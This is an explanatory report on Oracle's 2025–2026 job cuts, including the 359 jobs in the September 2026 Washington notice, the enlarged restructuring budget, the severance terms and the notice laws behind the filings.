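# Oracle's September 2026 layoffs: the 359 jobs in Washington state, the cuts in India and the link to AI spending

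## Oracle and its job cuts before September 2026

Oracle Corporation is an American software and cloud-computing company headquartered in Austin, Texas. On 14 September 2026 it began laying off staff in the United States and abroad, telling them by early-morning email that this was their last working day. A notice to Washington state listed 359 job cuts there. According to press reports, Oracle cut thousands more jobs in India, but the company gave no worldwide total. The two explanations in circulation are the cost of building data centres for artificial intelligence and the use of AI to do work that employees used to do. Oracle had already cut jobs in August and September 2025, and on a much larger scale in a round that began on 31 March 2026.

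### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. Its best-known product is a database, the software that banks, airlines, governments and other large organisations use to store and look up their records. Oracle also sells applications that use these records for accounting, purchasing, personnel and supply chains. Its NetSuite product combines such applications in one suite for small and medium-sized organisations. Oracle Health, which grew out of the health-records company Cerner that Oracle bought in 2022, sells software to hospitals and clinics. Servers, storage and consulting make up most of the rest of Oracle's business.

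For decades, Oracle's customers bought a licence, ran the software on their own machines and paid a yearly fee for support. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, support fees still brought in $19.8 billion of the company's $67.4 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026. But support revenue grew by only 1 percent, and sales of new licences fell by 9 percent. The growth came from Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), which rents out computing power, storage and networks from Oracle's own data centres. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77 percent in the year, from $10.2 billion to $18.1 billion, and overtook revenue from cloud applications for the first time in at least three years.

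AI companies drive much of the demand. Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and many developers would rather rent them than build their own data centres. Stocktwits' *Oracle Analyst Warns Of 30,000 Layoffs, Asset Sale As The Cloud Firm* (2026) named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among the customers for whom Oracle was raising money to add capacity. Oracle's remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in twelve months. Oracle expects to earn only about 12 percent of that sum in the following year, and it has to build the capacity before it can earn the rest.

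In September 2025 Oracle also split the chief executive's job between Clayton Magouyrk, who had run OCI, and Michael Sicilia, who had run its industries business.

### The fall from 162,000 to 141,000

Each year Oracle reports how many full-time employees it had on 31 May. The total fell from about 162,000 in 2025 (Oracle, 2025) to about 141,000 in 2026, according to the annual report it filed on 22 June 2026. That is a drop of about 21,000 people, or 13 percent. The workforce in the United States shrank from about 58,000 to 49,000, or by 15 or 16 percent, and the workforce in other countries from about 104,000 to 92,000, or by 11 or 12 percent.

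| Function | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 |

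Research and development lost the most people but remains the largest group, with about 30 percent of the staff. Services has 24 percent, while sales and marketing and cloud and software operations have about 18 percent each. Sales and marketing lost close to a fifth of its people, a larger share than any other large group. Cloud and software operations lost about a tenth of its staff, even though cloud infrastructure revenue rose by three quarters that year.

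Press accounts sometimes misdate these figures. The reduction of 21,000 took place in the year to May 2026, before the current fiscal year began, so it includes nobody who lost a job in the September round. The count is dated 31 May, and the filing came three weeks later.

The 21,000 is the net fall in Oracle's headcount, not the number of people it laid off. It equals everyone who left, including those who resigned or retired, minus everyone who joined. If Oracle had hired 10,000 people during the year, for example, 31,000 must have left, and the total alone would not show how many of them Oracle had laid off.

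In August 2025 the cloud unit was still recruiting while it cut jobs, according to two people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Cuts Cloud Division Jobs Amid Surge in AI Spending* (2025). Oracle also reported that it filled 20 percent of its openings above entry level from inside the company in fiscal 2026, which suggests that it hired outsiders for most of the rest. Such hiring would make the number of layoffs higher than the net figure implies. Resignations would have the opposite effect, especially if the company stopped replacing people. Ford (2026), writing for Bloomberg, described a hiring freeze in the cloud unit alongside the cuts then planned for 2026. If one percent of a workforce of 162,000 resigned and were not replaced, the headcount would fall by about 1,600 without any layoffs. The number of layoffs in fiscal 2026 could therefore be above or below 21,000.

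The sale of Ampere Computing, a chip designer, should have made no difference to Oracle's headcount, because Ampere's employees worked for Ampere. Oracle held only an investment in the company, although Oracle (2026) wrote in its June 2026 results release of selling "our Ampere chip business", which makes Ampere sound like a division of Oracle. Oracle's accounts classed Ampere as an equity method investee, meaning a company over which Oracle had significant influence but not control. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought Ampere outright on 25 November 2025, and Oracle received $4.3 billion for its interests.

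*A culture of caring and connection*, on Oracle's website, gives "130,000+" employees as of 21 September 2026, a week after the September round began. This total is the sum of three rounded regional figures: more than 55,000 in the Americas, more than 55,000 in Japan and Asia Pacific, and more than 20,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If Oracle rounded each down to the nearest 5,000, the real total could be anything from 130,000 to almost 145,000. That range includes the May figure of 141,000, so the difference of 11,000 may not reflect departures.

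### The cuts of August and September 2025

Both 2025 rounds fell within fiscal 2026, so they count toward the 21,000. Efrati, a reporter at the technology publication The Information, reported in *Oracle Axes U.S. Staff, Part of Plan to Lay Off Thousands* that the August cuts were part of a plan to lay off thousands of people worldwide, which followed discussions inside Oracle about cutting $1 billion in expenses. Efrati relied on a person with direct knowledge of the matter and could not learn how many people had lost their jobs.

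Official numbers exist only for parts of the United States. Federal law requires larger employers to give at least 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, called a WARN notice, and states publish the notices they receive. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud* reports that Oracle's August 2025 notices to Washington and California covered more than 300 jobs, including those of more than 85 software developers in California. A former employee told CRN that the worldwide total could run into the thousands, a guess that fits Efrati's account but doesn't provide a count.

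Several of the people who lost their jobs in August had worked on OCI, some of them on "sovereign" cloud services, which let governments and regulated industries keep data under their own country's rules. One had managed suppliers for data-centre projects worth more than $700 million. Two of the people who spoke to Bloomberg Law attributed some of the cuts to performance. These early rounds therefore did not simply move money from declining businesses to a growing one.

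More cuts followed within weeks. Outlook Business' *Oracle's Global Layoff Drive Continues; Hundreds of Jobs Cut Across US Cities* reports that California received notices for 187 jobs in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara. GeekWire found another 101 in a Seattle filing. Staff also reported job losses in the health division in Missouri, according to ITPro's *Oracle layoffs loom despite strong financial results*.

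The only credible worldwide figure for September 2025 comes from Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps a database of large restructurings. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) records more than 3,000 planned job losses across the United States, India, the Philippines, Canada, Romania and elsewhere, including 404 in Romania. The cuts affected OCI and Oracle Health, among other units. Eurofound compiles its entries from national media and company websites, so its total carries less weight than a filing. Still, the total is more than eight times the roughly 355 jobs in that month's California and Seattle notices, which suggests that US notices capture only a small part of a worldwide cut.

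### The March round

Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts. Ford wrote that the cuts would affect several divisions and that some would target roles the company expected to need less because of AI. On Tuesday 31 March, workers in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico, among other countries, received an email signed "Oracle Leadership" with no warning from their managers or human resources. It told them that Oracle had eliminated their roles as part of a wider organisational change and that this was their last day at work. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Oracle cut off their access to company systems almost immediately.

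Accounts differ on when the emails arrived. The Next Web (2026) reported that they arrived at about 6 a.m. local time in each country, while IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) reported that American staff received them at 6 a.m. on the east coast and 3 a.m. on the west coast, which would mean they were all sent at once.

LinkedIn posts described job losses in Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success and NetSuite, according to heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026), which drew on reporting by Business Insider. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) repeats later claims by some employees on Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, that their part of the company had lost at least 30 percent of its people. Those claims may be accurate for single teams, but they cannot be applied to the whole company.

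Nobody outside Oracle knows how many jobs the March round cut. CNBC's two sources said thousands, and Oracle declined to comment, as RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026) noted. Much higher figures soon circulated, most commonly 20,000 to 30,000, which the press credited to the investment bank TD Cowen and often gave as 18 percent of the workforce, a share that fits only the top of the range. The bank's figure was a forecast of how many jobs Oracle might cut to help pay for data centres. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, had reported it as up to 30,000 on 2 February, two months before the layoff emails went out. After 31 March, many outlets presented the forecast as an estimate of the jobs Oracle had already cut.

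Later coverage stated the figure more firmly. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs Globally in Sudden AI Pivot Including 12,000 Positions* reported that up to 30,000 people were dismissed in one day, an estimated 12,000 of them in India. The outlet's other article had "10,000+" in its headline.

The annual report makes the top of this range hard to believe, but does not rule it out. Oracle's headcount outside the United States fell by 12,000 over the whole of fiscal 2026, including the 2025 rounds. If India alone lost 12,000 people on 31 March, then either the combined headcount in all other foreign countries held steady over the year, or many of the dismissed Indian employees were still on the payroll at the end of May.

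The second possibility matters because a last working day and a separation date, when employment legally ends, can be weeks apart. *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), an unofficial tally of state notices on warnact-io.pages.dev, lists about 1,750 American jobs for the March round: 702 in California, 539 in Missouri, 475 in Washington (RTÉ gave 491) and 34 in New York. The Missouri jobs were due to end on 26 May, those in California and Washington on 1 June, the day after Oracle's annual headcount, and those in New York a month later. If Oracle counts people as employees until their separation date, the 141,000 still included more than two thirds of the jobs in these notices, and some of the March cuts will not appear until the May 2027 headcount.

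The tally is best read as a minimum. Oracle's American workforce shrank by about 9,000 over the year, and even excluding resignations and the 2025 cuts, the notices from four states are unlikely to cover everyone who was laid off.

### Reports of further cuts in August 2026

Oracle told investors in its annual report that it would continue to adjust its workforce under its existing restructuring plan and might start new plans.

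Seven weeks later Business Insider, citing people familiar with the plans and an internal document, reported that more layoffs were coming. Managers had been told to draw up lists of names, and some teams would lose a double-digit percentage of their staff. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs weeks after spending most of its $2.1 billion*, which summarised the report on 12 August, Oracle wanted the savings in place before its second fiscal quarter opened on 1 September. No layoffs on that scale had taken place by then, and the layoff emails went out on 14 September.

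## The budget set aside for the cuts

On Friday 11 September 2026, one working day before the layoff emails, Oracle disclosed that it expected its 2026 Restructuring Plan to cost about $2.8 billion, $700 million more than it had estimated in June. The plan covers severance and other exit costs, and it paid for most of the job cuts of fiscal 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts it has*, quoted the company's explanation that the increase covered "additional actions that we expect to take". Oracle's results release of 10 September had not mentioned the increase, and it named workforce restructurings only in a long list of general business risks.

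### Expected cost, recorded charge and cash

A US company that plans to cut jobs reports the cost in stages. Management approves actions such as layoffs or the ending of contracts and estimates the most they are likely to cost, and the company publishes this estimate in the notes to its accounts. The estimate does not reduce profit, because under US accounting rules a decision to cut jobs does not by itself create a debt. The company records a restructuring charge later, when it becomes liable for the money. For severance, that usually happens when it tells the employees or, under a standing severance policy, once the payments are probable and it can estimate them. The charge lowers that quarter's profit and creates a liability, which shrinks as the company pays people.

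In its accounts for June to August 2025, the plan's first quarter, Oracle expected the plan to cost up to $1,614 million (Oracle, 2025). It had recorded $415 million of this as a charge and paid $62 million of that charge in cash, so it still owed $353 million. The $1,199 million it had not yet recorded was only an estimate.

The extra $700 million of September 2026 was an estimate of the same kind. It did not reduce Oracle's profit for the quarter that had just ended, and Oracle did not have to put any cash aside, although Stanciuc's headline implies that it did. Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts As AI Data* (2026) described the full $2.8 billion as restructuring expenses, although Oracle had not yet recorded about a third of it. *AI基建太烧钱！甲骨文新增7亿美元重组预算 用于裁员补偿* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, was more accurate in calling it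 a total budget, though that word is still a little too firm because Oracle can revise the forecast up or down.

According to GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026), Oracle "spent" $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs in fiscal 2026. That was the expense recorded in its accounts, while the cash it paid out under all its restructuring plans that year was $1.34 billion.

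Oracle also excludes restructuring charges from the adjusted, or "non-GAAP", profit that it publishes alongside its official figure. Layoff costs therefore never reduce adjusted profit, but the salaries saved increase it.

### From $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion

Oracle's previous plan, begun in fiscal 2024, led to charges of $746 million over two years. Oracle first estimated that the new plan would cost more than double that amount, and has since raised the estimate twice.

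Oracle kept the estimate at $1.6 billion in its report for the quarter to November 2025, and had recorded $826 million of it by then. On 9 March 2026, a few days after the first reports that thousands of layoffs were coming, Fortune (2026) subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that Oracle had about $788 million left. Later that month Oracle raised the total to $2.1 billion, as CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) reported. The March round of layoffs came about three weeks after Oracle's results.

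| Quarter ending | Expected total cost | Charge in the quarter | Charges to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $1,614 million | $415 million | $415 million |
| November 2025 | $1,614 million | $411 million | $826 million |
| February 2026 | about $2,100 million | $156 million | $982 million |
| May 2026 | $2,103 million | $822 million | $1,804 million |
| August 2026 | about $2,800 million | about $94 million | about $1,900 million |

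The $822 million charge for the quarter to May 2026 is the full-year total in Oracle's annual report minus CRN's nine-month total. It is almost as much as Oracle recorded in the first half of the fiscal year, and it covers the period of the March round. Oracle had about $1.1 billion of expected cost left to record when the quarter began, and it recorded nearly 75% of that by the quarter's end. The March increase was therefore a fairly good sign that large cuts were coming soon.

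The figure for the quarter to August 2026 is less exact. In its September results release, Oracle (2026) reported $94 million of "restructuring and other" expenses, down from $415 million a year earlier. This line combines charges under the current plan with corrections to older plans and some unrelated items, so the plan's own charge could have been higher or lower. The quarter ran from 1 June to 31 August, so it included about 500 job cuts in Romania, which Stanciuc dates to June.

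Oracle's accounts indicate that it had already booked about $1.9 billion of the $2.8 billion. Stanciuc put the amount at around $2.1 billion, but that was the previous estimate of the plan's total cost, and Oracle had not recorded all of it when it raised the estimate again.

In fiscal 2026, Oracle's restructuring and other expenses came to $1,838 million, almost five times the $374 million of the year before. The annual report also gives two smaller figures, $1,804 million in charges under the 2026 plan and $1,779 million in total restructuring expense. The second is lower because Oracle reversed $25 million that it no longer expected to pay under older plans. Other operating expenses made up the remaining $59 million of the $1,838 million.

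The September round began two weeks after the August quarter closed, so most of its cost should appear in the accounts for the quarter to 30 November 2026, unless Oracle had already recorded some severance as probable. The $94 million could include little of that severance, because even the full amount would have paid for only about 1,000 people at $94,000 each.

Oracle changed the plan's stated purpose as the plan grew. In 2025 it attributed the plan to acquisitions and "certain other operational activities". By June 2026 the stated aims included greater efficiency through "the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Oracle also told investors that it had reinvested some of the savings in other staff, locations and equipment for its cloud business, so the plan's cost does not measure how much the company saved.

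### The split by division

Oracle divides the plan's cost among its three businesses and an "other" category. The table shows the split before the September increase, when the expected total was $2.1 billion.

| Division | First estimate, 2025 | Estimate in May 2026 | Recorded by 31 May 2026 | Not yet recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | $484 million | $786 million | $659 million | $127 million |
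| Hardware | $67 million | $83 million | $78 million | $5 million |
| Services | $326 million | $399 million | $307 million | $92 million |
| Other | $737 million | $835 million | $760 million | $75 million |
| Total | $1,614 million | $2,103 million | $1,804 million | $299 million |

"Other" is the largest category, at about 40 percent of the expected cost. It covers severance for employees outside the three businesses and some other costs of the plan. Oracle does not charge research and development or general administration to the three businesses, so "Other" probably includes severance for most of the engineers who lost their jobs. That would fit the headcount record, where research and development lost more people than any other function.

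Cloud and software accounted for $302 million of the $489 million that Oracle added to the estimate in March. Besides data centres and AI services, the division covers databases, applications and software support, including the sales staff for all of them, so the figure does not show that the cuts were concentrated in data centres or AI. Oracle publishes no separate restructuring figure for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI).

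Oracle's charges in its services division, which mainly does consulting and helps existing customers, rose from $98 million in the first half of fiscal 2026 to $209 million in the second. Charges in the "other" category fell from $407 million to $353 million over the same period. The cuts in the second half, which included the March round, seem to have affected services more than the earlier cuts did.

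### How many jobs $700 million might cover

Oracle did not say how many job cuts the increase would cover. Dividing the $1.84 billion cost of the previous year's cuts by the 21,000 fall in headcount gives one estimate, about $88,000 a job. At that rate, $700 million would cover about 8,000 jobs.

The 21,000 is the weakest part of this calculation because it is a net figure, not a count of layoffs. The new $700 million is 38 percent of the earlier $1.84 billion, so the method assumes it would cover 38 percent as many layoffs. That would be about 5,700 jobs if Oracle laid off 15,000 people with the earlier sum, or about 11,400 if it laid off 30,000.

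The severance and job figures also differ in timing. At the end of May, Oracle still owed $567 million under the plan, presumably largely to people laid off in the March round. The $1.84 billion includes severance for any of them still on the payroll that day, but the 21,000 excludes their jobs, which makes the cost per job look too high and the estimate of 8,000 too low.

The money also pays for contract terminations and other exit costs, but Oracle describes the costs charged to its three businesses as primarily severance. The other costs do not affect the estimate if they take up the same share of the new money as they did of the old. They would distort it only if Oracle now planned to end many more or many fewer contracts for each person it laid off.

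A change in the countries affected could make a much bigger difference, because severance depends on salary, length of service and local law. In an invented example, $700 million would cover 7,000 people at $100,000 each, or 28,000 people at $25,000 each. According to press reports, much of the September round was in India, where software salaries are generally far lower than in the United States. If India's share of the cuts was larger than in fiscal 2026, the money could cover well over 8,000 job cuts.

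Oracle had about $900 million left to record at the end of August because it had not used up the previous estimate, so the $700 million is not the budget for the September round. At the same rate, $900 million would cover roughly 10,000 jobs, but some of it may go on earlier cuts that turn out to cost more than expected. In fiscal 2026, Oracle added $164 million, or 10 percent, to its initial charges under the plan for this kind of revision.

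Some of the increase disclosed in September may also be for layoffs that take effect months later, especially in Europe. As Stanciuc explains, an employer planning collective redundancies in the European Union must consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. The dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that notice, and member states can extend the wait to 60 days. In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that dismissals without the required notice are invalid and that the employer cannot fix this afterwards.

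Given these uncertainties, 8,000 is not a reliable count of the people laid off in September. But the increase suggests that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs, even if not all at once. At $88,000 each, the 359 jobs in the Washington notice would cost about $32 million, less than 5 percent of the increase.

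## The 6 AM email, the severance terms and the roles cut

On Monday 14 September 2026, at about 6 a.m., Oracle employees in the United States began to receive an email signed "Oracle Leadership". The company wrote that it had eliminated their roles and that this was their last working day. *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the same day that Business Insider had a copy of the email and had spoken to three of the people affected. The San Francisco Chronicle also reported on the timing. Most other accounts of that morning repeat these two outlets or draw on employees' posts on LinkedIn, Reddit and Blind.

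### The morning of 14 September

Some employees lost access to their work systems before they knew they had lost their jobs. *'We are grateful'* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that their federated logins, which open many company systems with one account, stopped working first. Slack, the chat service, then disconnected, and the layoff email arrived after that. The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026) attributes a similar account of early lockouts to the San Francisco Chronicle, and The Jerusalem Post's *Oracle employees received 6 AM email* attributes one to Business Insider, so the claim does not depend only on anonymous forum posts.

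Other employees still had access when the email arrived. In it, Oracle warned that it would soon close their access to company computers, email, voicemail and files. Kanchwala adds in *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs* that Oracle reminded them not to keep or forward confidential information.

Oracle also asked for a personal email address for the separation papers. In the text that Chowdhury published, however, the company promised to send severance details and the termination date to the employee's Oracle address through the electronic-signature service DocuSign. The same email could have contained both instructions. Anyone already locked out of their Oracle mailbox would have needed the personal address.

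The Jerusalem Post reports that the emails went out at about 6 a.m. local time. If that is right, staff in New York heard three hours before staff in California. One guess is that Oracle closed accounts everywhere at once but sent the emails by time zone, which would explain why some people lost access before their email arrived.

The employees stopped work on 14 September, but those covered by the Washington notice legally remained employed until November. Kanchwala writes that the termination took effect the same day, which confuses the last working day with the separation date. Oracle left a similar gap between the two dates in March.

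Oracle could not give same-day notice in Ireland, where EU consultation rules apply. It began a collective redundancy process there and told staff that it planned to eliminate another 70 positions, according to *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (Chowdhury, 2026). Most of the positions were in engineering and development.

### The stated reason

Oracle's only explanation to the employees was that it had considered its "current business needs" and was eliminating their roles as part of a "broader organizational change". It had used both phrases, along with the sentence about the last working day, in a March email quoted in *Oracle slashes thousands of jobs to fuel AI infrastructure buildout*. Oracle also asked for a personal address in that email, according to Briefly's *Oracle cuts jobs across sales, engineering, security*.

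Oracle probably reused the template from its March email, because Business Insider quoted the main phrases from its own copy of the September email. The match is close enough, though, that the longer text in Chowdhury's article could be a reprint of the March email.

The email is a template written for thousands of people in different jobs, so it provides little evidence of why Oracle chose any one of them. The quoted passages do not mention AI, data centres or the employee's performance. They could equally fit a plan to save money for construction, a plan to automate work or an ordinary reorganisation.

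Oracle said almost nothing publicly about the layoffs. It gave no total and did not respond to requests for comment from Business Insider or Moneycontrol, an Indian financial news site. The closest thing to an explanation came from Hilary Maxson, Oracle's new chief financial officer, who described the restructuring as an effort to be more selective about where the company puts its money and its employees' time. According to Chowdhury's October article, Maxson indicated that the aim was not simply to have employees do more with fewer resources. That suggests Oracle meant to stop or shrink some activities, but her reported remarks do not identify them.

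### How much severance Oracle offered

Business Insider also obtained documents describing the severance package for US employees. The first reports gave the formula as four weeks of base salary plus one week for every year worked. An employee with 12 years' service and a salary of $180,000 would receive 16 weeks' pay, or about $55,400 before tax.

The detailed terms are slightly less generous. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations*, again citing Business Insider, reported on 21 September that the four weeks cover the first year of service and each later year adds one week. The same employee would then receive 15 weeks' pay, or about $51,900. This version is more likely to be right because it matches Oracle's standing policy and the March terms reported in IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*. A final partial year of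 six months or more counts as a full year, so someone with 11 years and seven months would also get 15 weeks.

Chowdhury wrote on 15 September that Oracle's standing policy capped severance at 26 weeks, but that the new documents did not specify a maximum. Free Press Journal's later article applied the 26-week cap to the September round. An employee reaches the cap after 23 years at the company.

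| Years of service | Weeks of base pay | Amount at a salary of $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $13,800 |
| 5 | 8 | $27,700 |
| 12 | 15 | $51,900 |
| 23 or more | 26 | $90,000 |

Under the standing policy, service runs from the date the employee most recently joined Oracle. A person who left after ten years, came back and worked two more would have two years' service.

The package that Business Insider described was for employees in the United States, although Free Press Journal's headline links the cap to the cuts in India. The table is therefore not a sound basis for estimating what staff in India received.

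Employees had to sign a severance agreement and return company equipment before Oracle would pay, and could expect the money about three weeks later. Severance agreements in the United States usually require employees to give up the right to sue over the job or the dismissal. Oracle's probably did too, but the published descriptions of its terms do not mention this. Oracle could also reclaim part of the money from anyone it rehired within six months.

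In a dispute over the March layoffs, one former employee claimed that Oracle counted pay for the 60-day notice period required by federal law as part of the severance, instead of adding severance on top, according to NDTV, the Indian broadcaster. It is not known whether Oracle did the same in September. If it did, about $29,700 of the 12-year employee's $51,900 would be notice pay, leaving about $22,300. An employee with five years' service would get no extra severance, because the eight weeks due under the formula are slightly shorter than the notice period.

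At least 90 people laid off in March signed a petition for better severance terms. Their requests included longer health cover and faster vesting of shares, but Oracle declined to negotiate, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by People Matters, a human-resources publication. The reported severance formula and cap were the same in September as in March.

Some other technology companies pay more severance. Chowdhury gives Salesforce's standard terms as at least nine or 13 weeks, depending on the role, plus three weeks for each year of service, up to 30 weeks. An employee with 12 years at Salesforce would reach that maximum, which is twice what Oracle's formula gives for the same service. Microsoft offered some employees as much as 39 weeks in its latest packages.

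In October Oracle expanded a separate programme under which eligible US employees could leave voluntarily with six weeks' pay. Chowdhury reports that it could serve as an alternative to a performance improvement plan, a formal process for underperforming employees. The layoff formula gives six weeks' pay after three years, so employees with longer service would get less by volunteering than by being laid off. The offer therefore makes most sense for recent hires and for people who think they might otherwise be dismissed for poor performance, possibly without severance.

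### Shares, bonuses and visas

Severance is calculated from base salary alone, which leaves out much of the pay of many senior engineers and managers. Technology companies often pay them partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's, in stages as the employee stays with the company. Free Press Journal reports that laid-off employees kept the shares that had vested and lost the rest. An engineer with $100,000 of unvested shares would lose more than the 12-year employee in the example gained in severance.

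Oracle also cancelled unvested stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees normally had three months to use vested options, or one month if the options came from a company Oracle had acquired. Some options would have expired sooner under their original terms.

Unvested options lapse when employment ends, but employees stop earning sales commission on their last working day. An employee with a November separation date might still receive options due to vest in October, but could earn no new commission after 14 September. Oracle would still pay commissions already earned. Employees lost eligibility for the corporate bonus when their employment ended, although those on sales and consulting bonus plans could collect what they had earned under their existing agreements.

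Employees can also pay part of their salary into Oracle's share purchase plan. Oracle refunded departing employees' contributions from the current cycle without interest, unless they left between 16 and 30 September or between 16 and 31 March, in which case the money went towards shares. Someone whose employment ended on 14 September would have missed the first window by two days, and a November separation date falls outside both.

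The reported package has no special terms for staff on work visas. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign employees, generally has up to 60 days after employment ends, or until their authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find another sponsoring employer, change status or leave the country. The immigration service typically counts from the last day for which the employer pays wages. A worker who stays on the payroll until November may therefore have extra weeks to look for a job, but a lump sum of severance does not remove the need for a new sponsor.

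### Which roles Oracle cut

Oracle did not publish a breakdown of the September cuts by job or division. The most detailed early account came from CRN, a trade publication for companies that sell and install other firms' technology. *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) draws on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former Oracle employees, from NetSuite, Oracle Health, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) and other parts of the company.

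Many of those laid off were engineers. One software engineer had worked for about a year on software that connects restaurants' tills to delivery apps, and another had built systems to process large sets of health data. Oracle also cut a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep online services running, and a member of the OCI technical staff who worked on how operators gain access to the cloud.

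Support staff lost their jobs too, including an engineer who had been at Oracle for about 12 years and handled difficult problems with business software and US Defense Department applications. The engineer's profile described using ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools to analyse logs and resolve faults. The profile of a security analyst with about eight years at the company listed automation with OpenAI's Codex. Using AI at work evidently did not protect everyone from the cuts, but neither profile shows whether AI took over the work.

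One executive in customer success, which helps existing customers use and renew their software, had been with Oracle for about 26 years. Without the cap, the severance formula would give that person 29 weeks' pay. Millward also found people who worked with Oracle's partners, including a senior director who had developed tools for its partner network.

The most surprising case was a programme manager who had led repair work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, in OCI's data centres. The job included keeping enough of them available to strategic partners to meet Oracle's service commitments. Meanwhile, Oracle was still hiring for data-centre construction, power systems and AI delivery, according to Amanda Goodall, a recruiting analyst whom Kanchwala quotes. Goodall interpreted this as a shift of labour from Oracle's older businesses to AI infrastructure, which may be true overall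 even though this manager worked directly on AI infrastructure.

CRN's review of a few dozen LinkedIn posts shows that the cuts reached a wide range of jobs, but it cannot show which jobs were hit hardest because it covers only people who chose to post. Those looking for work have a reason to post, while those who plan to retire or want privacy may not. Engineers and customer-facing staff may also use LinkedIn more than other employees do. CRN's readers are particularly interested in partner-facing jobs, which may have influenced its choice of examples. Calculating the rate of job loss in each role would also require knowing how many people held that role before the cuts.

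Chowdhury's October article says 546 employees were affected in Oracle's American cloud infrastructure organisation. Software developers, infrastructure engineers and managers were among the worst hit, much as in CRN's posts. But Chowdhury does not specify which round of layoffs the figure covers, and it may include people who lost their jobs in March.

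## The Washington state filing and what it shows

The firmest figure for the size of the September round covers only Washington state. Oracle notified the state's Employment Security Department, which publishes layoff notices, that it was cutting 359 jobs. Wixey (2026), in *Oracle to lay off 359 Washington workers in November*, reported on 16 September that the cuts covered staff at two Seattle offices and remote workers. Notice laws required Oracle to disclose this number, but the company gave no figure for the rest of the world. Because of the same laws, people whose last working day was 14 September remained legally employed until 13 November.

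### The federal notice law

Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act, in August 1988, and it took effect in February 1989, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Employers planning a mass layoff or the closure of a workplace must give the affected employees, the state and the local government 60 days' notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that workers can use the time to look for another job or retrain, while officials arrange help for them. The law covers employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff.

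The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025) summarises the federal and state thresholds for a mass layoff. Under the federal rules, cutting 500 or more full-time jobs at one site within 30 days always qualifies. Cutting 50 to 499 qualifies only if those jobs make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce. A company can therefore lay off thousands of people across many offices without owing all of them notice.

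An employer that gives too little notice owes each employee back pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. It also risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day if it fails to notify the local government, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*. If 359 people earned $180,000 a year on average, 60 days' back pay would cost about $10.6 million, while the civil penalty for the same period would be at most $30,000. Employees have to sue in federal court to recover the back pay because the department has no role in seeking damages, according to its *Plant Closings and Layoffs*.

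### What Washington's own law adds

Washington's version, the Securing Timely Notification and Benefits for Laid-Off Employees Act, took effect on 27 July 2025, less than three weeks before Oracle's first notice of that summer. It also requires 60 days' notice, but it applies to any employer with 50 or more full-time employees in the state. It defines a mass layoff as the loss of 50 or more full-time jobs within 30 days, regardless of their share of the workforce. The statute, as it stands in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 6106* (2026), does not include the federal 33 percent test, although the Washington Employment Security Department's *Washington state expands federal WARN Act requirements and penalties* repeats it.

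This difference may be why the 359 figure exists. Because the cut was smaller than 500 jobs, federal law would have required a notice only if it took a third of the staff at one site. That is possible for a small office but unlikely for Oracle's Seattle-area operation as a whole, where the cut was about 9 percent of the roughly 3,800 people employed in autumn 2025.

US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America*, a dataset built from state records since 1988, lists no Washington notice from Oracle before August 2025 and four between then and the end of March 2026. The dataset is incomplete, since it lacks the Missouri notice from the March round. Still, Oracle may have cut smaller numbers of jobs in Seattle in earlier years without having to report them, so the sudden increase in notices partly reflects a change in the law.

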